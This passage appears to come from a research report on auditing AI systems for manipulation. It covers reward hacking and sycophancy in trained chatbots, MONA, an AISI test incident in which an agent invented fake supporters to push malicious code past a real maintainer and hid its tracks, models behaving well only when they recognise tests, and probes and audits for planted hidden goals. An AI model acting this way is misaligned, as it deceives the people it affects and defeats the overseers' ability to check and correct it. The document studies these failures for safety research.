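The chatbot became more cheerful, and users gave it more hearts, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also started saying goodbye when the conversation gave it no reason to, because users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. An auditor could have guessed from the reward that the chatbot would become more flattering. To predict the goodbyes, the auditor would have needed the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart.

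Needless goodbyes are not manipulation, and the experiment did not test for targeted harm. It shows that training on real users' approval changes a chatbot's behaviour in unplanned ways. Simulated users rewarded dangerous encouragement, but the experiment does not show that real users do too.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

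OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

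Two changes that are each harmless alone can combine badly. Suppose the amateur photographer asks the photo-editing company's chatbot whether her pictures are good enough to sell. A candid reply scores 8 on the company's main reward and 5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering reply scores 7 and 9.

| Training | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | **8** | 7 |
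| Add thumbs-ups with a weight of 0.2 | **9** | 8.8 |
| Revise the main reward, which now gives flattery 7.5 | **8** | 7.5 |
| Make both changes | 9 | **9.3** |

The candid reply still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher after both. An auditor therefore needs to know what the company rewards, how much weight each reward carries, and how different replies score.

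OpenAI's tests missed the problem for two reasons. Its evaluations before release generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly chosen groups of users, and the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the company had used user approval as a reward in training, so approval was a poor test of whether that reward had done damage.

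Accounts differ on what the staff noticed. OpenAI reports that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises New York Times reporting, says the team responsible for the model's tone did warn that it was too sycophantic. The article also says the version won the A/B test because people came back more often, and that the company put this result ahead of its staff's judgement.

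An incentive audit could probably have predicted the direction of the change. Five months earlier, Williams and colleagues had warned about training on thumbs-up ratings. But auditors who objected to every use of such ratings would also block useful ones, since a thumbs-down often means an answer was wrong. To predict that this particular update would fail, OpenAI would have had to test the changes in combination. With three changes, it could have trained the full update and three versions that each left one change out, then tested all four for sycophancy.

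The audit would mainly have helped by showing which test was missing. Evaluators who know that a reward depends on approval know to test for sycophancy and to distrust satisfaction scores.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and, as a first remedy, promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This discourages flattery that users soon regret, but it can also reward a chatbot for lastingly changing what satisfies them, as when Alice's assistant left her content with an unhealthy diet.

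### What an auditor must know

To judge whether training rewards a chatbot for influencing people, an auditor needs at least five kinds of information.

1. The auditor needs every reward signal and its weight, along with the rules for choosing which version to release. A company that never trains on approval can still select for it by releasing whichever version brings back the most users. Han and colleagues recommend predicted hearts as one of several checks on new releases, so the same signal can affect both training and selection.
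2. The training data show which behaviour earned approval and what the chatbot could see about each person. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target individually than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has much more to work with.
3. The time horizon determines which later events can reward an earlier message. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to increase the harm noticeably. They expect this to change as training methods improve.
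4. If the company repeatedly retrains on conversations with its latest model, small tendencies can grow. A habit that became half as common again in each round would go from 2% of replies to about 51% in eight rounds.
5. The auditor also needs evidence of how behaviour generalises. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits learned in one setting often appeared in others. A company might therefore train its chatbot on sales conversations and find the damage in customer support.

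A developer could disclose the first four from its records without running new experiments, but even the developer may not know the answer about generalisation. To study it, an outside auditor would need permission to train versions of the model or to test copies saved during training.

### Influence that the written objective does not reward

Even complete records of the rewards would leave gaps, as experiments on deliberately persuasive models show. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK. It was published before the contest between AI and elite debaters.

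The researchers first trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage of the study. A company could exploit the same loophole by training a model to imitate its best sales transcripts. In the study, imitation raised persuasiveness by only 0.26 points on the 100-point attitude scale, too small an effect to detect, and increased the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points.

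A second method worked better. The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the software sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat a much larger version of GPT-4o.

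The selection software did not alter the chatbot, so an audit limited to the chatbot's training would have found no reward for persuasion. Yet the software had chosen every message users received for its persuasiveness. An incentive rule therefore has to cover any software that chooses among a model's replies.

Instructions from a business can also make a model more influential without further training. Across the study, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Accuracy also fell, as it did with GPT-4o. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70% to 56%.

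The models seem to have made false claims as a by-product of making more claims, rather than because false claims were more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims without becoming detectably more persuasive. An auditor who asked only whether the reward favoured false statements might therefore answer no and miss a fall in accuracy.

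Ordinary development can have larger effects than deliberate training for persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers found this change by measuring the models' effects, but they could not trace it to an incentive because OpenAI had not published enough about its training.

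Finally, training can produce goals that nobody rewarded directly. Eshuijs and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat in a developer's real training environments and then misbehaved on unrelated safety tests. A reward for passing software tests has no obvious connection to persuasion, so an incentive audit for manipulation would probably ignore it. To find such a goal, auditors have to examine the finished model, and researchers have practised doing this on models with planted goals.

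### How MONA removes rewards for long plans

An auditor can't list every manipulative plan a capable system might discover. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a method that Farquhar and colleagues tested on a coding agent, doesn't require such a list because it changes which consequences of an action can affect its reward.

The developers first divide a task into steps small enough for an overseer to judge, such as single replies. As in the coding experiment, each step then receives its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next.

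Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step *t* with everything that follows:

*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

MONA credits it only with

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

where *r*ₜ is the immediate reward, *T* is the last step and *A*ₜ is the overseer's estimate.

Suppose the photo-editing company rewards its chatbot for sales. The photographer asks about prices, and the chatbot can either answer plainly or first ask whether she has ever lost irreplaceable pictures. The question makes her anxious, so she is more likely to buy the £45 plan when the chatbot's next message mentions that the plan includes backup. Neither reply earns a reward immediately, but the question leads to an average reward of 10 and the plain answer to 4, so ordinary training favours the question.

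Under MONA, an overseer reads only the opening message. The overseer gives the plain answer 3 because it seems useful and the question 1 because it seems beside the point, so training favours the plain answer. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the question as a sales tactic, as long as they see no good reason for asking it.

An experiment on loan applications supports this reasoning. An agent had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent could therefore gain by conveying nationality in a way the monitor didn't detect.

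The agent trained in the ordinary way learned to do this through tone. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor did not detect this. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality. Swapping the nationality on an application greatly reduced the ordinary agent's performance but hardly affected the MONA agent's.

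The researchers also used a small grid world in which an agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task after the first box. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and score twice, but the MONA agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this result and began testing overseers whose approval is learned.

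The main drawback of MONA is that a system can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a brilliant move that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would have scored that move poorly. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, both because of this drawback and because they expected developers to catch most reward hacking in those systems by monitoring. They do prove that if the approval matches how well an expert would do from each point onwards, a perfectly trained system earns at least as much reward as the expert.

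The protection also depends on keeping real outcomes out of the overseer's estimate. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model completed each task, and the result served as the approval. The agent went back to encoding nationality. A sales company would make the same mistake if its overseers scored messages by whether they had led to purchases.

### Persuading the person who approves

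The best argument for incentive targets is that they can prevent manipulation nobody would recognise. The loan experiment supports this for multi-step plans, but the argument is much weaker when one step is enough to persuade the overseer. MONA does not remove the agent's incentive to influence its overseer, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

In the example about lost pictures, training favours the plain answer only because the overseer gives the anxious question a 1. If the chatbot can make the question sound like good customer care, the overseer might give it a 5, and training will favour the question again. In the therapy and political settings that Williams and colleagues designed, the chatbot replied only once, so MONA would have had no later rewards to remove and, with users as the approvers, would have changed nothing.

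Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough to evaluate reliably. For persuasion, even a single message may be too large a step. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found full conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, depending on the model, so the single message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. If overseers respond as those participants did, judging one message at a time would still expose them to most of the persuasive effect.

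A separate overseer should be harder to influence than the user, because the overseer can take more time, check the facts and judge a purchase without wanting the product. But Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. The overseer might read a neutral list of a message's claims, prepared by another model, instead of the message itself. That would reduce the influence of clever wording, but it would also hide any manipulation that works through wording, as the loan agent's did.

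Incentive targets therefore still depend on human resistance to persuasion, but they depend on fewer people. A company can't protect millions of users from every message, but it can train, equip and test a few hundred overseers. This advantage will shrink as models become more persuasive.

Researchers could measure how much of it remains with the coin-flip method from the trial of professional analysts. They would flip a coin to decide whether a model argues for or against a proposed step, then record how far the overseers' approval followed the coin. If approval moved by 72 points, as the analysts' choices did, it would mostly reflect the model's advocacy and would be dangerous to reward. Developers could repeat the test with each new model and stop training on approval once the effect passed a limit set in advance.

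## An AI agent that misled a software maintainer: attributing intent from behaviour

Investigators who study an AI agent's deception afterwards may know nothing about how its developer trained it. They have to infer its aims from what it did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem in July 2026, when an agent in one of its own tests invented several people to help get malicious code past the maintainer of a public software project. The agent's conduct is strong evidence that it was trying to win the maintainer's approval. It is harder to establish whether the agent was trying to deceive a real person, and a more skilful persuader would have left much less evidence of either aim.

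### The incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a routine test in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times across seven models, with internet access and without the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions.

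In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of an open-source project. It submitted a change containing malicious code, then used fake identities to press one of them to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

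### What the records showed about purpose

The investigators used software to search the transcripts of every run and then read them. They also had the traces the agent had left in public. The sequence of actions is more informative than any single action. One account under a false name could have many explanations, but several accounts that all support the same change are hard to explain unless someone wants that change approved. The agent's reaction when challenged is even stronger evidence, because it pursued the same aim by a different method. Its working notes also ranked its next steps and included a fallback in case the maintainer did not respond.

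AISI concluded that the agent took these actions to complete the challenge. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, or not to. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

It is unclear from the records whether the agent thought the maintainer was a real person. It called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise, and AISI described the evidence as mixed in its first report.

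### Three definitions of intent

Formal definitions of intent compare what an agent did with what it would have done if its action had been unnecessary or useless. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action if doing so made no difference to that outcome. The paper makes three assumptions to work out what the agent would have done instead.

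- The agent has beliefs about what each available action might cause, expressed as probabilities.
- It places a value on each complete way that things could turn out.
- It picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from legal categories of intent and deliberately assumes little about how an AI system operates. To directly intend a result, an agent must want it and foresee that its action can cause it. The agent also intends anything it uses as a means to a result it wants. In Ashton's example, a robotic surgeon attempts a risky operation on a patient who would certainly die without it. If the operation kills the patient, the surgeon did not intend the death, even though it foresaw that this could happen.

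Ashton also covers oblique intent, the legal term for the almost certain side effects of something an agent intends directly. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) formally defines it in a way that an investigator can apply without knowing what the agent values.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on both. In the simplest version of their definition, an agent that takes action *a* intends outcome *o* if some other action *a*′ would have been just as good for it, provided that *a*′ was sure to cause *o* too:

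EU(*a*′, if *a*′ also causes *o*) ≥ EU(*a*)

where EU is expected value. Suppose approval is worth 10 to the agent in the incident, and sending messages from fake accounts costs it 1 in time and effort. The messages convince the maintainer that independent users support the change, which raises the chance of approval from 10% to 60%. Sending them is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, and staying silent is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. The table shows what silence would be worth if one of the outcomes were certain to happen anyway.

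| Outcome that happens anyway | Value of silence | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer approves the change | 10 | Yes |
| The maintainer believes that independent users support it | 6 | Yes |
| The maintainer loses an afternoon to the dispute | 1 | No |

An agent can also have several reasons for one action. Suppose the messages are certain to bring both approval and useful information about the project, each worth 3. Sending them is then worth 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. If only one benefit were guaranteed without the messages, silence would be worth 3, so the agent would still send them, and the simple version would wrongly find that it intended neither benefit. Silence would be the better choice, worth 6, only if both were guaranteed. The full definition therefore has three conditions.

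1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes that the action brings about in certain circumstances.
2. If another action were sure to bring about the same set in those circumstances, it would be just as good for the agent.
3. No smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would be enough.

The third condition excludes the maintainer's lost afternoon, because adding that loss to the set makes no difference. It also excludes luck, so the agent did not intentionally cause approval on any day when the maintainer would have approved the change whatever anyone wrote.

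Ward and colleagues argue that their definition of intention corrects a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, which implies that an agent can intend something it doesn't believe it can influence. They also prove that an intention is possible in a causal diagram exactly where an instrumental control incentive is possible, so the podcast company's diagram would also show which intentions its recommender could have. Finding out which intentions a particular agent has requires evidence about its beliefs and values, or about how its behaviour changes with its circumstances.

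### If approval had been certain

The counterfactual test for the incident is whether the agent would still have sent its messages if the maintainer had been certain to approve the change. Investigators can approximate this by restarting a copy of the agent from just before it wrote to the maintainer and telling it that the project will accept the change.

If the copy sends nothing, the original agent was probably writing to win approval. Investigators would need to rule out unrelated reasons for the copy's silence, such as taking the news to mean that the whole challenge was over. They could check whether it went on to use the approved code. Approval was useful only as a means to that next step, so an agent that had been pursuing it should move straight on.

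If the copy still sends its messages, the result is harder to interpret. The copy may have a second reason for writing, such as gathering information. It may not trust the promise of approval and be writing in case it is broken. Or it may gain nothing by stopping, and so have no reason to prefer silence. Investigators can address this last possibility by limiting how many actions the copy may take, so that each message uses up an action it could have put to other use. The result suggests that the agent wasn't writing for approval at all only if investigators can exclude all three explanations. In that case, it was perhaps repeating a pattern from the many accounts of hacking in its training text.

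### The approval, the false belief and the side effects

An agent can intend to get approval without intending to deceive anyone. It might wrongly classify its code as harmless, submit it, and argue for it honestly. This agent and the one in the incident would both stop writing once approval was certain, so testing for that doesn't distinguish them. A rule against manipulation needs a separate test of whether the agent intended the maintainer to believe something false.

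For that test, investigators should keep approval uncertain but make the false belief useless. They could tell the copy that this maintainer judges only the code and ignores messages of support. If the agent created fake supporters to influence the maintainer's beliefs, the copy would have no reason to create them, but it would still have reason to improve the code. Similarly, investigators could check whether the photo-editing company's chatbot drops its midnight deadline for customers who ignore deadlines.

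The maintainer's lost afternoon is a different case, closer to an example from Ward and colleagues. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend its destruction. Under oblique intent, he would still be responsible for it, because it was an almost certain result of what he did intend.

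Oblique intent works well as a standard for harm but not for influence. If foreseeing a change in belief were enough for manipulation, the mathematics tutor would count as a manipulator, just as under an overly strict incentive test. The intent target should therefore require that the agent used the false belief or the bypassed reasoning as a means. Foreseen side effects can then count towards how serious the offence is.

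### What AISI's replays found

AISI has run experiments close to this counterfactual test. Long-running agents write summaries of their own progress so that they can continue after running out of memory. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) produced such a summary just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, edited it and let the model carry on. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

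The researchers first replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as characters. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. One stated that the route through the maintainer's project would not lead to the protected data. None made approval certain, so these replays tested whether the agent would continue when its action was useless, but not whether it would continue when the action was unnecessary.

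With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Read literally, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test implies that it was not attacking to solve the challenge, because it attacked even when that would not help. A better explanation seems to be that, despite the clarifications, Mythos 5 acted on the belief that the attack would help. The researchers questioned it after every turn of those runs, and as the attack went on, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it complete the challenge. In 18 of the 25 runs, another model judged that the evidence Mythos 5 had received since the edit pointed against any connection between the maintainer and the exercise.

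Intent depends on what an agent believes, even when the belief is wrong. Philosophers discuss the case of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill him in that way. Similarly, an agent that believes a maintainer is a simulated character may not intend to harm a real person. But it still intends whoever controls the project to believe that independent people support the code, so a finding of intended deception doesn't depend on whether the agent thought its target was real.

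A rule also should not accept every mistaken belief as an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for the maintainer being simulated, and found none for the maintainer being real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence of a simulation a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 12%, it cited the date being 2026, which was correct. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they lacked the training records to confirm it. If a sincere mistake were a complete defence, developers would have little reason to correct that tendency.

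Asking the agent what it knew does not resolve the matter. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. Five other models also frequently attacked when they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

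Adding a section that explicitly told the agent not to attack had a much larger effect. Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs, so it was not repeating a fixed routine. This gives an investigator useful evidence of goal-directed behaviour, but it is worrying that an order stopped most attacks when 16 facts about the maintainer had not.

### Whether language models can intend anything

People readily describe the incident in terms that imply intent. Arghire (2026) writes in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* of the model's "severe overreach and dishonesty", and dishonesty normally means trying to mislead. Ward and colleagues cite a warning by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan that words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" encourage people to treat AI systems as human. On this view, a language model produces plausible continuations of text, so an agent exposed to text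 about hackers will produce what a hacker might do next. Carroll and colleagues are similarly cautious, describing a manipulative system as acting as if it were pursuing an incentive.

Ward and colleagues reply that intent can be defined by testable behaviour. By their definition, an agent that reliably changes its actions when an outcome becomes certain was acting for the sake of that outcome. The definition requires a stable pattern of goal-directed behaviour, but doesn't depend on consciousness or anything else inside the agent. Someone who thinks that Mythos 5 was only playing a hacker can accept this. An agent that invents supporters and hides its tracks when challenged is just as dangerous to the maintainer if it is playing a part.

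This seems a good answer for regulators, but it relies on a strong assumption. Ward and colleagues show that the behavioural definition matches the one based on beliefs and values if the agent keeps choosing the best available action as its environment changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Mythos 5 falls well short of these conditions. It pursued a route that it had described as useless in its own notes, and its conduct did not match its answers.

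The agent's behaviour also varies between runs, since language models choose their words partly at random. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about a fifth of its runs in the original test. An investigator can attribute intent to the agent in one of those runs, but attributing it to the model as a whole would be misleading. The better measure for a model is how often it pursues the outcome, and how much less often it does so when the outcome is certain or useless.

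### How persuasive skill hides purpose

Much of the evidence against the agent exists because it was not persuasive enough. The maintainer's resistance led it to try more identities, and the public challenge led it to alter its earlier activity. If its first message had succeeded, the investigators would have had one polite request and no record of how the agent responded to refusal. Superhuman persuasion has so far been demonstrated in short text conversations about political issues and charitable giving, not in code review, but an agent that was as persuasive there could often succeed on its first attempt.

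Subtle influence is also harder to identify. Creating a fake account is a distinct event that software can count, but honest programmers also mention a weakness only in the last paragraph or describe a risky change as routine. The only sign of intent is that the agent does these things slightly more often when approval is at stake, and detecting a small difference takes many runs. If guaranteeing approval reduced the share of runs with fake accounts from 60% to 10%, about 15 runs of each version would usually be enough to show it. If it reduced the share of messages that bury a weakness from 10% to 5%, the evaluator would need about 430 of each.

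A persuasive agent might also influence the investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, an automated monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look justified. A model's visible reasoning, and probes that read its internal activity, may reveal more about intent than its conduct does, but they have problems too.

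Models that recognise a test may behave well only while it lasts. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. However, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did this much more often. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

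The distortion can be large. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misleads reviewers in those, but misleads them in 20% of the runs it treats as real work. An evaluator will measure a rate of 2%, while the rate in actual use will be close to 20%.

A model that concludes its surroundings are simulated causes the opposite problem, because it may misbehave in the belief that nobody can get hurt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, since Mythos 5 also concluded that a real person was simulated.

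### Experiments that would test intent

The replays changed many facts at once, so we can't tell from them which facts mattered. A proper test of the agent's purpose would be to restart it many times from the same saved point, changing one fact at a time.

| Fact the agent learns | What it should do if it was deceiving people to win approval |
|---|---|
| The project will accept the change anyway | Stop writing to the maintainer |
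| The project no longer accepts outside changes | Look for another route |
| The maintainer ignores messages of support | Stop creating supporters |
| One honest message would work just as well | Send it, unless deceiving costs no more |
| An unrelated detail about the project | Carry on as before |

The last row is a control. If an irrelevant edit also stops the messages, the agent is reacting to the editing and not to what it learned. The evaluators should question separate copies of the agent, so that asking whether the maintainer is real doesn't influence what the original does next. They also need to check that the agent has accepted each new fact, because the 16 clarifications show that it may not have.

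Outsiders can't do any of this from a transcript alone. They also need the agent's saved state and permission to rerun the same version of the model, and AISI had both. Its researchers also had access to the models' full reasoning, and an agreement with Anthropic governed who could read the unredacted transcripts. A regulator that wanted to judge intent after an incident would have to require companies to preserve the agent's state as well as its messages.

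AISI's experiments covered open attacks in cybersecurity challenges, which are very different from subtle persuasion. A software company could study subtle persuasion during real work in its own offices, where the agent would have less reason to suspect a test. Staff would agree in advance to take part, and the company would give its coding agent tasks in which every possible solution has a weakness the evaluators already know. Before the agent describes its solution, software would show it one of three messages, chosen at random: that a colleague will decide whether to accept the work, that a colleague will read the description but will not decide, or that the company will accept the work automatically.

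An honest agent should mention the weakness equally often to a colleague who can refuse the work and to one who can't. If it omits the weakness more often with the one who can refuse, it is probably doing so to get the work accepted. The comparison group needs a reader, even a powerless one, because an agent may reasonably write less when nobody will read the description. The evaluators would count what the agent omits rather than how many colleagues it convinces, so the test would still work on an agent that convinced all of them.

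## Models with planted hidden goals: attributing intent from reasoning and internals

AISI's replays showed how the agent's behaviour changed with its circumstances, but nobody could check whether the investigators had identified its purpose correctly. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a goal in a model and asking other people to find it, which lets them score each auditing method against a known answer. Auditors with good access have found many planted goals, and classifiers based on a model's internal activity have become good at detecting lies. It is much less clear that either approach would detect a model that influences people by telling them true things.

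### The first audit of a hidden goal

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the goal of pleasing reward models, which grade an AI's replies during training. They first trained it on made-up documents about flaws in reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of those flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model went on to exploit other flaws that it had encountered only in the documents. Learning only the rewarded habits would not explain this, so the result is fairly good evidence of a goal.

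Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. The three teams that had its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training data found the goal. Their methods included trick questions, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

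The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the exercise doesn't show which kind of access mattered more. The data also contained the documents used to plant the goal. If the photo-editing company's chatbot had learned from thousands of rewarded sales to hurry customers, its training data might contain no description of the tactic for an auditor to find.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

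*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of exercise into a repeatable test. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One version flatters every user, and another secretly tries to make users emotionally attached to it. For each behaviour, they trained two models on conversations that demonstrated it and two on documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method for half of them.

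The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with each model and use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Has the model continue varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Supplies the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
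| Adjusts the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools took the model out of its usual role, in which it had learned not to reveal its hidden goal. None of them examined the model's internals. A second AI wrote varied prompts for each tool, and without those prompts the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity helped the auditor with the easiest models, raising its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools slightly lowered its success rate. For models that learned from demonstrations before this stronger training, success averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A manipulative chatbot trained on real conversations would probably resemble these models more than the ones that learned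 from documents.

The auditor reliably found flattery and attachment-seeking by chatting with the models, because both show up in ordinary replies. Selective behaviour was harder to find. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor usually missed this until it had the model write users' messages. The model then invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the auditor knew whom to impersonate. The same method might expose chatbots that, like those trained on simulated approval, exploit only vulnerable users.

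A regulator couldn't use these success rates to judge how reliable a finding of intent is. The auditor had ten guesses, and every model in the benchmark had a hidden goal, so the test doesn't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. False findings are a real risk, since the models that researchers had adjusted for honesty often confessed to misconduct they hadn't engaged in. Identifying a behaviour is also easier than establishing its purpose. A chatbot that flatters people may be copying flattering text without using flattery to get anything.

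### How a probe detects a lie

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. Researchers usually build one in four steps.

1. They collect replies that they can label as honest or deceptive.
2. They run the model on each reply and record its activations.
3. They choose a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive replies and low for honest ones.
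4. They run the probe on harmless conversations and set the alarm threshold so that it flags only a chosen share of them, such as 1%.

The most common design, a linear probe, turns the weighted sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and *p* is the estimated probability that the reply is deceptive.

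In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built probes for Llama 3.3 70B from simple examples, such as replies to instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, including one in which the model hid insider trading and one in which it deliberately did badly on a safety test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still considered it too weak for a robust defence.

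*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used far more training data, 163,016 transcripts, and larger probes that read several layers and many words at once. One test used two models with different planted goals. Both models denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, so nobody could tell the transcripts apart by reading them. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, which shows that activations can contain evidence about a model that its words do not. This is a substantial improvement, since an earlier team had found probes ineffective in this setting.

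### Whether the test cases involve intent

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Many test cases may instead be reflexes, like the behaviour of a dog that whines to go out as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes.

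The loan agent trained in the MONA experiments, which conveyed applicants' nationality through its tone, is ambiguous in the same way. It may have planned to evade the monitor or acquired a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the agent's training was so narrow.

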